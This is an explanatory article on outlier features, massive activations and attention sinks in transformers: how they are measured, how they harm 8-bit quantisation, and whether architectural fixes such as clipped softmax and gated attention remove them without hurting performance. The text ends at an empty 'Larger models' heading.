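# Training transformers without outlier features: architectural fixes and how well the resulting models perform

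## What are outlier features, and how are they measured?

In a trained transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, outlier features are coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest on most text the model processes. They form during training without being designed in, and they appear in models of many sizes from many developers. A handful of them among thousands of coordinates can determine whether a model still works after compression. Researchers have proposed several design changes that keep these values small. Comparing models trained with and without those changes is one way to test whether the large values are useful.

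### The residual stream, attention and normalisation

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. The width $d$ is 768 in a small model and several thousand in a large one. Each vector then passes through a stack of blocks, and in the usual modern arrangement each block computes an update and adds it on:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$$

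The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream, and its $d$ numbers are its coordinates (papers also call them dimensions, channels, features or neurons). Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Blocks only add to the stream, so a large value stays there until a later block adds its opposite. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced this in Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters (learned numbers). The fourth of its 64 blocks adds extreme values to the stream, and the 62nd cancels them.

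Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model of 200 million parameters and found that a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. They had expected a strong signal to spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each, because the architecture doesn't favor any coordinate. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through full matrices, so one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same model. They provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which treats each coordinate separately.

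An attention block contains several heads. For a given token, a head computes a score for every token it has access to, converts the scores into weights, and outputs the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors (the value vector is what a token contributes to the average). The conversion is the softmax function:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Softmax turns attention scores of 3, 0 and 0 into weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Every weight is positive and the weights always sum to one, so a head cannot give zero weight to everything. One account traces outliers to this constraint, because a head with no relevant token to draw on must still put its weight somewhere.

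Normalisation layers, the "Norm" in the first formula, divide a token's vector by its own overall size before a block uses it. Two versions are common:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta \qquad\quad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}\odot\gamma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and $\beta$. The divisor depends on all the coordinates, so one very large coordinate shrinks the others. For example, RMSNorm with every entry of $\gamma$ set to 1 leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. If the last entry is 100 instead, the divisor rises to about 50 and the output is (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2.00).

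### Three kinds of outlier

An outlier feature is a single coordinate that has unusually large values on most tokens. In the definition that later studies start from, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, required a coordinate's magnitude to reach 6 or more in at least 25% of the layers and on at least 6% of the tokens. In a transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 such values in a single text of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, call the same phenomenon a residual sink. The values need not be very large in absolute terms. In Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, the largest value anywhere in the residual stream is 38.5, yet coordinate 1572 exceeds all the others on token after token.

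Massive activations are far bigger and far rarer than outlier features. They occupy a few coordinates of a few tokens, often only the first token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a working definition of a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. They found a value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in the layer they examined were massive, all in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the first token and the first full stop or line break.

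An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content, so it appears in the softmax weights rather than as a value in the residual stream. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Separator tokens act as sinks in BERT, an older language model, as do patches of plain background in image models. The survey also gives a formal test, which counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average total by some factor. One earlier study set that factor at 1,000. Because the attention weights each token gives out sum to one, the average total is always exactly 1, so a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer cannot contain a sink under that threshold.

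The same coordinate can hold both a massive activation and an outlier feature, so telling them apart requires comparing its values across tokens. Sun, Chen and their co-authors applied the 2022 criteria to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features, respectively, none of which shared a coordinate with a massive activation. But in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qiu and colleagues measured values above 1,000 on the first token in coordinates 1806 and 1423. Coordinate 1423 was also unusually large on most other tokens, which makes it an outlier feature as well.

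Massive activations and attention sinks tend to fall on the same tokens, and they can disappear together while outlier features remain. For example, GPT-OSS, OpenAI's openly released model, has a learned extra term in its softmax. Qiu and colleagues found outlier features in this model, but no massive activations or attention sinks on its real tokens.

Many papers call all of these "outliers", which makes their results hard to compare. Elhage and colleagues use the word for any single value above 6. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, use it for any value more than six standard deviations from the mean of the layer's output. More than 97% of the outliers they recorded in BERT occurred at separators, full stops and commas, which makes them closer to massive activations than to outlier features. A change reported to remove "outliers" may therefore remove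 only one kind.

### What one large value does to 8-bit storage

Engineers encountered outliers as an obstacle to quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory, and arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers also uses less energy. The simplest method is to scale a set of numbers so that the largest magnitude becomes 127, then round each one to a whole number. Reversing the scaling approximately recovers the originals.

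In a blog post, Dettmers (2022), *llm int8 and emergent features*, worked through a typical vector of ten numbers, listed here from the smallest magnitude to the largest:

0.08, −0.10, −0.23, −0.28, −0.29, 0.34, −0.38, −0.53, −2.11, −67.0

Without the last number, −67, the largest magnitude in the vector is 2.11, so the quantization levels are 0.017 apart and the other nine numbers come back almost unchanged. With −67 included, the levels are 67/127, or about 0.53, apart. Rounding to these levels turns −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08 into 0, and −0.38, −0.28, −0.29 and −0.53 into −0.53, but leaves −67 unchanged. Dettmers puts the mean error at 0.12 for this vector, compared with 0.015 for vectors without an outlier, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

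The obvious remedies don't work well. Narrowing the range and cutting off whatever falls outside it makes the large value badly wrong, and Bondarenko and colleagues note that frequently no setting gives an acceptable balance between this error and the rounding error in the other values. Using a separate scale for each token doesn't help, because an outlier feature is present in most tokens' vectors. Removing the outlier coordinates badly damages the model. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier features of trained models to zero, at most seven coordinates, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

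Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier coordinates, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and put everything else in 8. For a model with 13 billion parameters, perplexity was 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 with the simple 8-bit recipe and 12.45 again with the split. With the simple recipe, this model did worse than the one half its size, which scored 14.59 in 8 bits. They linked the failure to a jump in how widespread outlier features were. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100% and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. The jump appears partly because the growth is plotted against parameter count. Plotted against perplexity, the growth is smooth, and smaller models already have some outliers.

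Splitting the numbers this way requires running two kinds of arithmetic side by side, so engineers would prefer a model that doesn't need it. They aim for W8A8, where both the weights (the learned matrices) and the activations (the values computed from the text) are in 8 bits. Weights are fairly easy to compress, even to 4 bits, but activations are harder because they contain the outliers. A BERT-base model that Bondarenko and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had a perplexity of 4.49 at full precision but was unusable in W8A8, with a perplexity of about 1,294.

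This is why most of the evidence on training without outliers comes from quantisation papers. Their goal was a model that still performs well after compression, but they also had to report its performance before compression to show that removing outliers did not do more harm than good. The performance before compression is the result that matters for judging whether outliers are useful to the model.

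### The measures

The simplest measure is the largest absolute activation value. It is easy to read, but it depends on the overall scale of the activations and on where in the network it is measured. Bondarenko and colleagues measure it at the output of the attention layers and average it over a validation set, which gives 735 for ordinary BERT-base. Qiu and colleagues report the peak in the residual stream, which is about 6,000 for their ordinary two-billion-parameter model. These two figures therefore do not show that the second model's outlier problem is eight times as bad.

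The max-to-median ratio does not depend on scale. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) computes it by dividing the largest magnitude in a token's vector by the median magnitude, and usually averages the result over tokens. The ratio is 1 when all coordinates have the same magnitude, and it has no upper limit. For the ten numbers above, it is about 213, but only about 7 without the −67.

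Kurtosis is the most common measure and the easiest to misread. In ordinary statistics it compares the average fourth power of a set of deviations with the square of their average second power, so a few extreme values push it up sharply. A bell curve scores 3. He and colleagues do something more specific. For each coordinate $j$ they first compute $s_j$, its root-mean-square value over all tokens, and then take

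$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^2\right)^2}$$

This score ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to $d$, when a single coordinate dominates. If the ten numbers above were the whole data set, the score would be 9.98 out of 10.

Bondarenko and colleagues also report kurtosis, but they measure it on the attention layer's output and average it over layers. Their figure for BERT-base is 3,076. The 2024 measure cannot exceed the model's width, which is 768 for BERT-base, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. Elhage and colleagues compute kurtosis within each token's vector and average it over tokens. They chose this measure to test whether particular coordinates are special, and a random rotation of the residual stream brings it back to almost exactly 3.

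The 2024 measure averages over tokens first, but this does not separate outlier features from massive activations. A value of 2,000 on just one token in 2,048 gives its coordinate a root-mean-square of about 44, the same as a coordinate with a value of 44 on every token. A high score therefore shows that some coordinate is unusually large, but not which kind of outlier is responsible.

The measures can also contradict each other within a single experiment. Bondarenko and colleagues trained a small version of OPT, a language model from Meta, with a modified softmax. The largest value fell from 340 to 63, but kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728. W8A8 perplexity worsened from 21.2 to 37.2, as the higher kurtosis would suggest. The researchers had no explanation for this result.

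W8A8 perplexity measures the damage from quantisation directly, but it depends on the quantisation recipe as well as on the model. Quantising ordinary OPT with 125 million parameters raised its perplexity from 15.84 to 21.18 in the 2023 study and from 16.00 to 63.4 in the one by He and colleagues. The two models' perplexities were nearly equal before quantisation and differed threefold after it, so W8A8 perplexity, like kurtosis, is safe to compare only with the baseline from the same study.

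## What would it show if a model without outliers worked as well?

Suppose a transformer trained so that outliers never form predicts text as well as its baseline, the ordinary model trained on the same data. If the new model also contains a substitute, a component that supplies the effect the outliers had, then the match shows only that outliers can be replaced, not that they do nothing. How to interpret the match therefore depends on what that effect might be, and one suggestion is that outliers suppress noise.

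### The noise-suppression conjecture

A language model has to represent far more features of a text (that a word is a surname, say, or that a sentence is in French) than it has coordinates. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction in the residual stream and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference between features. If the directions of two features overlap by a tenth, one present at strength 5 adds a false 0.5 to the reading of the other.

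In a 2023 hackathon report, *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues asked whether transformers develop outlier features to damp this interference. Raising one value is easier than changing how a model encodes thousands of overlapping features, so a model might learn to switch on a "noise suppression feature" wherever interference is likely.

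The suggestion appears as a series of questions in one paragraph of the introduction, and the experiments don't test it. They use a one-layer model whose activation function, SoLU, amplifies large values in the feed-forward block and shrinks small ones. The "smearing" hypothesis of the title is that such a model spreads its weaker features over many neurons and that LayerNorm helps to recover them. Bagiński and colleagues looked for a group of neurons with low values before LayerNorm but a large effect on the output after it. They found no such group and no compelling evidence of smearing. They also warn that they wrote the report quickly and didn't check the results carefully.

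Nobody seems to have tested the noise-suppression conjecture directly since then. The most closely related idea is outlier-driven rescaling, the hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues that outliers act through normalisation to set the size of all the other values. They say they did not investigate why training needs such rescaling, and noise suppression is one possible reason.

### Why shrinking a vector doesn't clean it

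Take a token's vector with 1,024 coordinates, of which 1,023 have size 1 and one has size 100. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1023\cdot 1^2 + 100^2}{1024}} \approx 3.28$$

RMSNorm divides every coordinate by this number. With every entry of the learned vector $\gamma$ set to 1, the ordinary coordinates become about 0.30 and the outlier about 30.5. Without the outlier, the ordinary coordinates would be 1. The outlier need not disturb the next block, because $\gamma$ can shrink it right after the division. In one model that Qiu and colleagues examined, the entry of $\gamma$ for the outlier coordinate was as low as 0.004, while most of the others stayed close to 1. An entry of 0.004 would reduce the 30.5 to 0.12.

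So one coordinate can shrink all the others. This probably doesn't reduce noise relative to signal, though that conclusion comes from the formula and not from an experiment. The ordinary coordinates contain signal and noise mixed together, and RMSNorm divides both by 3.28. If the next block would have read a feature at strength 3 with interference of 1, it now reads 0.91 and 0.30, which is still a ratio of 3 to 1.

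For the outlier to help, some later step has to treat small values differently from large ones, or compare the shrunken vector with something that did not shrink. A feed-forward neuron could do the first, for example by outputting the amount by which its input exceeds 0.5, and zero otherwise. Without the outlier, readings of 3 and 1 become 2.5 and 0.5. With it, readings of 0.91 and 0.30 become 0.41 and 0, which removes the noise. But a neuron with a threshold of 1.64 and smaller output weights would do the same without any outlier. An outlier of constant size therefore gives this neuron nothing that training couldn't have built into its weights. To be useful, the outlier would have to be larger on tokens with more interference, which is the possibility raised in the hackathon report.

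A token with a large outlier has a smaller value vector, so it contributes less to the averages that other tokens receive. This is useful if the token is noisier than its neighbors. But the same shrinkage also affects the attention scores. If the attending token's vector is 3.28 times smaller, scores of 3, 0 and 0 become 0.91, 0 and 0, and the softmax weights go from 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 to about 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22, so the token takes in more from irrelevant tokens. It isn't obvious which effect would matter more.

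A block that receives a smaller input will often produce a smaller update, and because the residual stream itself does not shrink, the token's vector changes less. This would protect the token from an update that was mostly noise, but it would also weaken anything useful in the update.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) argue in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that a block's computation depends far more on the direction of a token's vector than on its size, because each block normalises its input. This is right when the whole vector grows, since multiplying every coordinate by ten leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged. They add that a single coordinate can grow very large without much altering the next computation. That is plausible for a massive activation, which already makes up nearly all of its token's vector, but not for the example above, where one coordinate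 reduced the others by more than two-thirds.

McClendon and colleagues also test an explanation, which they credit to Chen, Lin and Yao, that large values are useful only during training. Gradients (the signals that tell each weight how to change) pass backwards through the network during training, and a normalisation layer divides them by the same root mean square. The first token receives gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it, and a very large vector there keeps their total small. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, gradient size multiplied by root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, roughly as the explanation predicts. A finished model no longer computes gradients, so it would not need the large values under this explanation.

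### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Outliers might be a by-product of the training algorithm that doesn't improve the model, as in Elhage and colleagues' explanation, which attributes them to the Adam optimizer. They might instead do something useful that another component could do as well, or something that nothing else can do. Three kinds of experiment should give different results depending on which possibility is true.

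| Hypothesis | Train with a substitute | Train with no substitute | Delete after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | Matches baseline | Matches baseline | Damage possible |
| Useful but replaceable | Matches baseline | Worse than baseline | Damage likely, unless the use is confined to training |
| Irreplaceable | Worse than baseline | Worse than baseline | Damage likely, unless the use is confined to training |

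The two training columns distinguish the hypotheses far better than the deletion column does. If a model trained with a substitute matches its baseline, that rules out the third hypothesis, at least for that kind of outlier at that scale. Either of the first two could still be true, and only training without a substitute can decide between them.

Failures are harder to interpret. If a model with a substitute does worse, the substitute may be a poor one, so even many such failures would not establish that outliers are irreplaceable. A model with no substitute may do worse because the method of suppressing outliers did some harm of its own. A penalty on large values changes what training optimises, and clipping distorts the values it limits.

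The noise-suppression conjecture doesn't correspond exactly to any one row. If a model without outliers worked as well with nothing in their place, that would count heavily against the conjecture. The same result in a model with a gate (a learned multiplier, usually between 0 and 1) would not, because the gate could now be suppressing the noise. It would, however, refute the stronger claim that only outliers can suppress the noise.

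Evidence that outliers are useful would also not show that they suppress noise, because they may have other uses. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, traced outlier features in the last layer to a simple rule of always predicting common words, which the other coordinates can outweigh when a common word would be wrong. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose that massive activations stop tokens from mixing in the middle layers. When they removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the massive activation did not form, and the share of heads treating that token as a sink fell from between 85 and 100% to zero. Preventing mixing in this way works through attention weights and doesn't involve superposition, though it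 could be called a kind of noise suppression if text from other tokens counts as noise.

### Deleting outliers from a finished model

The most dramatic evidence that outliers matter is in the last column of the table. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) searched BERT-base for coordinates whose LayerNorm parameters, the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Two coordinates qualified, 308 and 381. Setting both parameters to zero for these coordinates in all 12 layers, a change to 48 of the model's roughly 110 million numbers, raised its loss (its average prediction error) on Wikipedia text from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random coordinates gave an average loss of 2.31 over 1,000 tries. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, zeroing the outliers raised the loss from 1.99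 to 7.85.

The damage depended on the outliers occupying the same coordinates layer after layer, not on their size alone. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed 48 parameters chosen for having the largest scales anywhere in BERT-base, the loss reached only 2.74. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated the original result in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* and linked the outliers to how often tokens occur.

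These results show that *this* transformer depends on its outliers, which is a weaker claim than that transformers need them. Every other weight in the model was trained with the outliers present. Removing the outlier from the example above means the ordinary coordinates leave RMSNorm at 1 instead of 0.30, more than three times the size that every later matrix was trained on. That change could break the model even if the outlier had never improved a single prediction. A transformer designed to train without outliers might not need them.

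Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, meaning they trained it further, on a set of language tests called GLUE. When they disabled both outlier coordinates after fine-tuning, scores fell by between 8.6 and 44.1 points, depending on the test. When they disabled the same coordinates before fine-tuning, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, because the other weights made up for nearly all the loss with a little training. A collapse after deletion is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform if it had a chance to adjust. The experiment doesn't show that BERT could have learned its general knowledge of language without outliers, and the researchers expected a strong recovery anyway, because even a BERT with random weights can learn these tests fairly well.

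Sun and colleagues, in their 2024 study of massive activations, changed at most four values at a single layer of LLaMA2-7B. Setting those values to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the values to their averages over 100 texts, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The model depended on the massive activations being large but made no noticeable use of their variation from text to text.

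This second result counts against the noise-suppression conjecture, at least for massive activations, because a value that could be replaced by a constant isn't responding to the amount of interference in each context. However, the conjecture is about outlier features, which the averaging test did not cover. Running the test on them would be an easy way to learn whether their variation matters.

The same researchers also trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. It never formed massive activations, and it performed as well as the ordinary GPT-2. Together with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B, this suggests that a trained model can depend on massive activations even if a model trained with a different architecture doesn't need them, although the two models are very different in size.

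Deleting outliers can also do little damage even when they are useful. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's report on a family of image models, describes outlier features that grew throughout the training of a seven-billion-parameter model. Penalising them during training made the model worse, while removing them from the finished model changed little. This is the reverse of the pattern in BERT. One possible explanation is that the large values helped only during training, though the penalty itself may have caused the harm. Similarly, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models as large as GPT-2 XL. If outliers act only through normalisation, a finished GPT-2 apparently doesn't need their effect.

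Redundancy is a further complication, because removing coordinates one at a time can understate their combined effect. In a partly trained Pythia-410m, an open research model, McClendon and colleagues found that removing any one of the three leading coordinates reduced attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three together reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

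### How a match can mislead

Training comparisons avoid these problems, but a model without outliers can match its baseline for reasons that have nothing to do with outliers. The most common is that the substitute makes the model more capable in some other way, which hides any harm from losing them. Qiu and colleagues partly guarded against this by trimming the feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter count the same when they added a gate after every normalisation layer. But even at the same parameter count, a gate allows computations that the old design could not perform. They compared a gate that computes a separate multiplier for each coordinate with one that computes a single multiplier for the whole vector. Both reduced outlier features by a similar amount, but the gate with separate multipliers beat the baseline, while the gate with a single multiplier performed about as well as the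 baseline. The improvement therefore probably came from the finer control, and the single multiplier is the better test of whether losing outliers harms performance.

Tuning matters just as much, because different designs work best at different learning rates (the size of each training step). When Qiu and colleagues replaced the normalisation layers with a function that treats each coordinate separately, training broke down at the baseline's learning rate, so they tried four lower rates and reported the best result. Testing only the baseline's rate would have made the new design look like a failure. A comparison can also favour the new design unfairly, if researchers tune it carefully and leave the baseline at its old settings.

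A model's final loss also depends on its random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training. Qiu and colleagues report one final loss for each design, and several of the differences they discuss are 0.003 or smaller. We would need repeated runs to tell whether gaps that small come from the design or from chance. Outliers also vary a good deal between runs. McClendon and colleagues found that three versions of Pythia-410m, trained with different seeds, shared none of their top three outlier coordinates.

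Many comparisons also use small models, because training each design from scratch is expensive. Sun and colleagues name this as a limitation of their GPT-2 experiment. Outlier features become much more widespread as models grow, so a small model may lose little without them. Comparisons that stop training early might also miss whatever fully developed outliers do. On the sink token of Pythia-410m, the largest ratio between the size of one coordinate and the next largest was close to 1 early in training and about 17 at the end, after 143,000 steps. The models that McClendon and colleagues trained themselves, for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, never developed a gap like that.

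Finally, the model may still have outliers. GPT-OSS does, so its success doesn't show whether a model can do without them. Large values can also move to where nobody is measuring them. One design by Qiu and colleagues multiplies the vector by learned numbers just before normalisation. The residual stream then looks much flatter, but the large values reappear inside the normalisation step and shrink the other coordinates as before.

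## Does letting attention heads output nothing stop outliers?

In the best-known attempt to train models without outliers, Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023 that outliers are a side effect of the way attention heads avoid changing a token. They gave heads an easier way to do this, in two alternative designs, and compared the resulting models with ordinary ones. Because both designs replace the role that outliers are thought to play, matching the ordinary models would show only that outliers can be replaced.

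### From a no-op to a large value

An attention head often has nothing useful to add to a given token's vector. Its ideal output is then a no-op, meaning zero or close to it. Softmax makes this harder because the head's weights must sum to one, but the head can come close by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is almost zero.

Bondarenko and colleagues found this pattern in BERT-base. They fine-tuned the model on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and recorded the outliers in the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 10 and 11. More than 97% of the outliers were at separators, full stops and commas, and they appeared in only seven of the 768 coordinates. The third attention head gave nearly all its weight to those tokens, whose value vectors were small. For some inputs, it also gave part of its weight to other tokens, so it updated a few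 vectors and left the rest almost unchanged. A small image model showed a similar pattern, with patches of plain background in place of punctuation.

The researchers chose the third head because coordinate 180, which has the most outliers, lies in the third group of 64. This connects the head to the outliers only loosely, since every head computes its queries, keys and values from all 768 coordinates. The overlap between the outlier tokens and the sink tokens is better evidence.

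Concentrating attention this heavily requires a large gap between attention scores. Suppose a text has one separator and 127 other tokens, which all have the same score. For the separator to get 99% of the weight, its score must be about 9.4 higher than the others. For 99.9%, the gap must be about 11.8. Each further tenfold cut in the leftover weight adds another 2.3, and reaching exactly zero would take an infinite gap.

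A head computes these scores from normalised vectors, and normalisation limits how large a coordinate can be. In a vector of 768 coordinates where all but one equal 1, raising the remaining coordinate from 100 to 1,000 only raises its value after RMSNorm from 26.7 to 27.7. Bondarenko and colleagues conclude that the preceding feed-forward block has to produce very large values to spread the scores widely enough. Because softmax never reaches zero, training keeps pushing the scores further apart, so the outliers should keep growing as training continues.

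The least secure step in the explanation is that training widens the spread of the scores by enlarging the feed-forward output. Larger query and key matrices would also widen it, as would a larger learned scale in the normalisation layer, and the explanation includes no reason why these don't grow instead.

### Clipped softmax

The first design replaces softmax with a version that can output exact zeros:

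$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(s)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

The constants $\zeta \geq 1$ and $\gamma \leq 0$ stay fixed during training (this $\gamma$ is not the learned scale in normalisation layers). The formula stretches the attention weights from the range 0 to 1 to the range $\gamma$ to $\zeta$, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

With $\gamma=-0.03$ and $\zeta=1$, a weight $w$ becomes $1.03w-0.03$, and clipping sets every weight below about 0.029 to exactly zero. If a head attends equally to 128 tokens, each weight is 0.0078, so all of them become zero. The head can therefore perform an exact no-op with equal scores, whereas ordinary softmax requires a very wide gap between scores. A clipped weight also passes no gradient back, which removes the pressure for ever larger values.

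However, clipping restricts what a head can compute. At most 34 tokens can have weights above 0.029, so the head can no longer average over the whole text. Clipping also shrinks moderate weights. Ten tokens with a weight of 0.1 each end up with 0.073 each, which adds up to 0.73 instead of 1.

Bondarenko and colleagues varied the two constants separately on BERT-base, using texts of 128 tokens. Raising $\zeta$ to 1.03, which allows exact ones, left the largest value at 741, against 735 in the baseline. Lowering $\gamma$ to −0.03, which allows exact zeros, cut it to 20. This also improved perplexity from 4.49 to 4.41 at full precision and from 1,294 to 4.55 in W8A8. Changing both together brought no further benefit.

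The effect of changing $\gamma$ also roughly fit the explanation. A head that attends equally to 128 tokens outputs nothing only when $\gamma$ is below about −0.008. The largest activation was 688 at −0.003, 407 at −0.005, 198 at −0.01 and 39 at −0.015, so most of the drop came around that threshold. Perplexity was best at −0.01, at 4.35, although fairly large outliers remained. At −0.04 it was 4.51, slightly worse than the baseline.

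A fixed $\gamma$ wouldn't suit every text length, because the average attention weight in a text of $T$ tokens is $1/T$. The researchers therefore set $\gamma=-\alpha/T$, which removes weights up to roughly $\alpha$ times the average. In tests with a six-layer BERT trained on lengths from 32 to 256 tokens, values of $\alpha$ between 2 and 4 reduced outliers at every length while keeping perplexity good.

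### A gate on each head

The second design leaves softmax alone and multiplies each head's output by a gate:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(G(x))\odot\mathrm{softmax}(s)\,V$$

Here $V$ contains the value vectors, and the sigmoid function maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Each head has its own small function $G$, which takes 64 coordinates of the token's vector and outputs one number. If that number is −4.6, the gate is about 0.01, and the head's output shrinks to about 1% of what it would be without the gate, whatever the attention weights are.

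The simplest gate has 65 parameters per head. In BERT-base this comes to 780 per layer, and the gates in all layers together make up less than 0.009% of the model's parameters. Training with this gate takes 3 to 8% longer, depending on the model. BERT did best with a slightly larger gate with four hidden units, but this gate lengthened training by 28%.

The gate's starting value affects both outliers and performance. When gates began almost fully open, the models turned out much like ordinary ones, with strong outliers, possibly because a gate needs many training steps to close. When gates began almost closed, outliers stayed small but the models performed much worse. Starting values between 0.25 and 0.9 worked for the six-layer BERT, and between 0.1 and 0.5 for the image model.

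A sigmoid gate, like softmax, never outputs exactly zero. If gates still remove outliers, then an exact zero can't be essential, and how easily a head can get close to zero is probably what matters.

### How the models performed

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base and OPT-125m on books and Wikipedia. They also trained ViT-S/16, a 22-million-parameter image model, on the ImageNet photo collection. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

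The paper's summary of its results is slightly misleading for two of the three models. The new OPT versions also used weight decay, a steady pull towards zero during training, on the learned scales of the normalisation layers, and the new ViT versions had an extra normalisation layer at the input. The baselines in the summary lacked these changes, but the paper's appendix includes baselines that have them. The table below shows both sets of baselines.

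| Model and design | Quality at full precision | Largest value | Kurtosis | Quality in W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT-base (perplexity, lower is better)** | | | | |
| Baseline | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| Gate | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |
| **OPT-125m (perplexity, lower is better)** | | | | |
| Baseline | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.18 |
| Baseline + weight decay on scales | 15.96 | 87.7 | 2,080 | 39.46 |
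| Clipped softmax + weight decay on scales | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 | 37.20 |
| Gate + weight decay on scales | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.02 |
| **ViT-S/16 (accuracy in %, higher is better)** | | | | |
| Baseline | 80.75 | 359 | 1,018 | 69.24 |
| Baseline + extra normalisation | 80.98 | 81.1 | 24.5 | 79.62 |
| Clipped softmax + extra normalisation | 80.89 | 73.7 | 22.9 | 79.77 |
| Gate + extra normalisation | 81.01 | 79.8 | 19.9 | 79.82 |

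The clearest result is for clipped softmax on BERT, where perplexity improved by 0.10 and runs with different seeds differed by only about 0.01. Six of the seven values of $\gamma$ in the detailed sweep beat the baseline, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single value. The gate improved perplexity by 0.04, which is close to the variation between its two runs, and the simplest gates only matched the baseline.

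A better method of choosing the weight range removes most of the difference after compression. With it, ordinary BERT's perplexity fell from 1,294 at W8A8 to 6.49, even though the weights were reduced to 6 bits. Under the same recipe, clipped softmax scored 4.56 and the gate 4.71, so both still have an advantage.

On OPT-125m, the gate works without weight decay. It lowered perplexity from 15.84 to 15.50, the largest activation from 340 to 35.8, and perplexity with 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8) from 21.18 to 16.25. A model of this size apparently does not need very large activations to predict text well.

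A no-op keeps noise, in the broad sense of unrelated text, out of a token's vector. The gated models' attention patterns show that they still perform no-ops, so outliers are not the only way to keep out this kind of noise, at least in small models. Outliers may also be an imperfect way, since Bondarenko and colleagues note that an ordinary head attempting a no-op still adds a little noise to the vector. They suggest that this noise could act as regularisation, which might help the model generalise, but they didn't test the idea.

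The image model's results don't fit the no-op explanation well. Almost all of the improvement came from an extra normalisation layer at the input, which gives heads no new way to output nothing. That layer alone cut the largest value from 359 to 81 and raised W8A8 accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding clipped softmax or a gate as well changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less. A gate without the extra layer reduced the largest value to 86, but full-precision accuracy fell from 80.75% to 80.62%. Making no-ops easier therefore seems to be one way to shrink this model's outliers, but not the only one.

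The largest value and the kurtosis are also limited evidence, because both describe the output of attention layers, while according to the explanation, the worst outliers occur in the output of feed-forward blocks. W8A8 performance is better evidence because the researchers quantised almost all of the model's activations.

### Larger models

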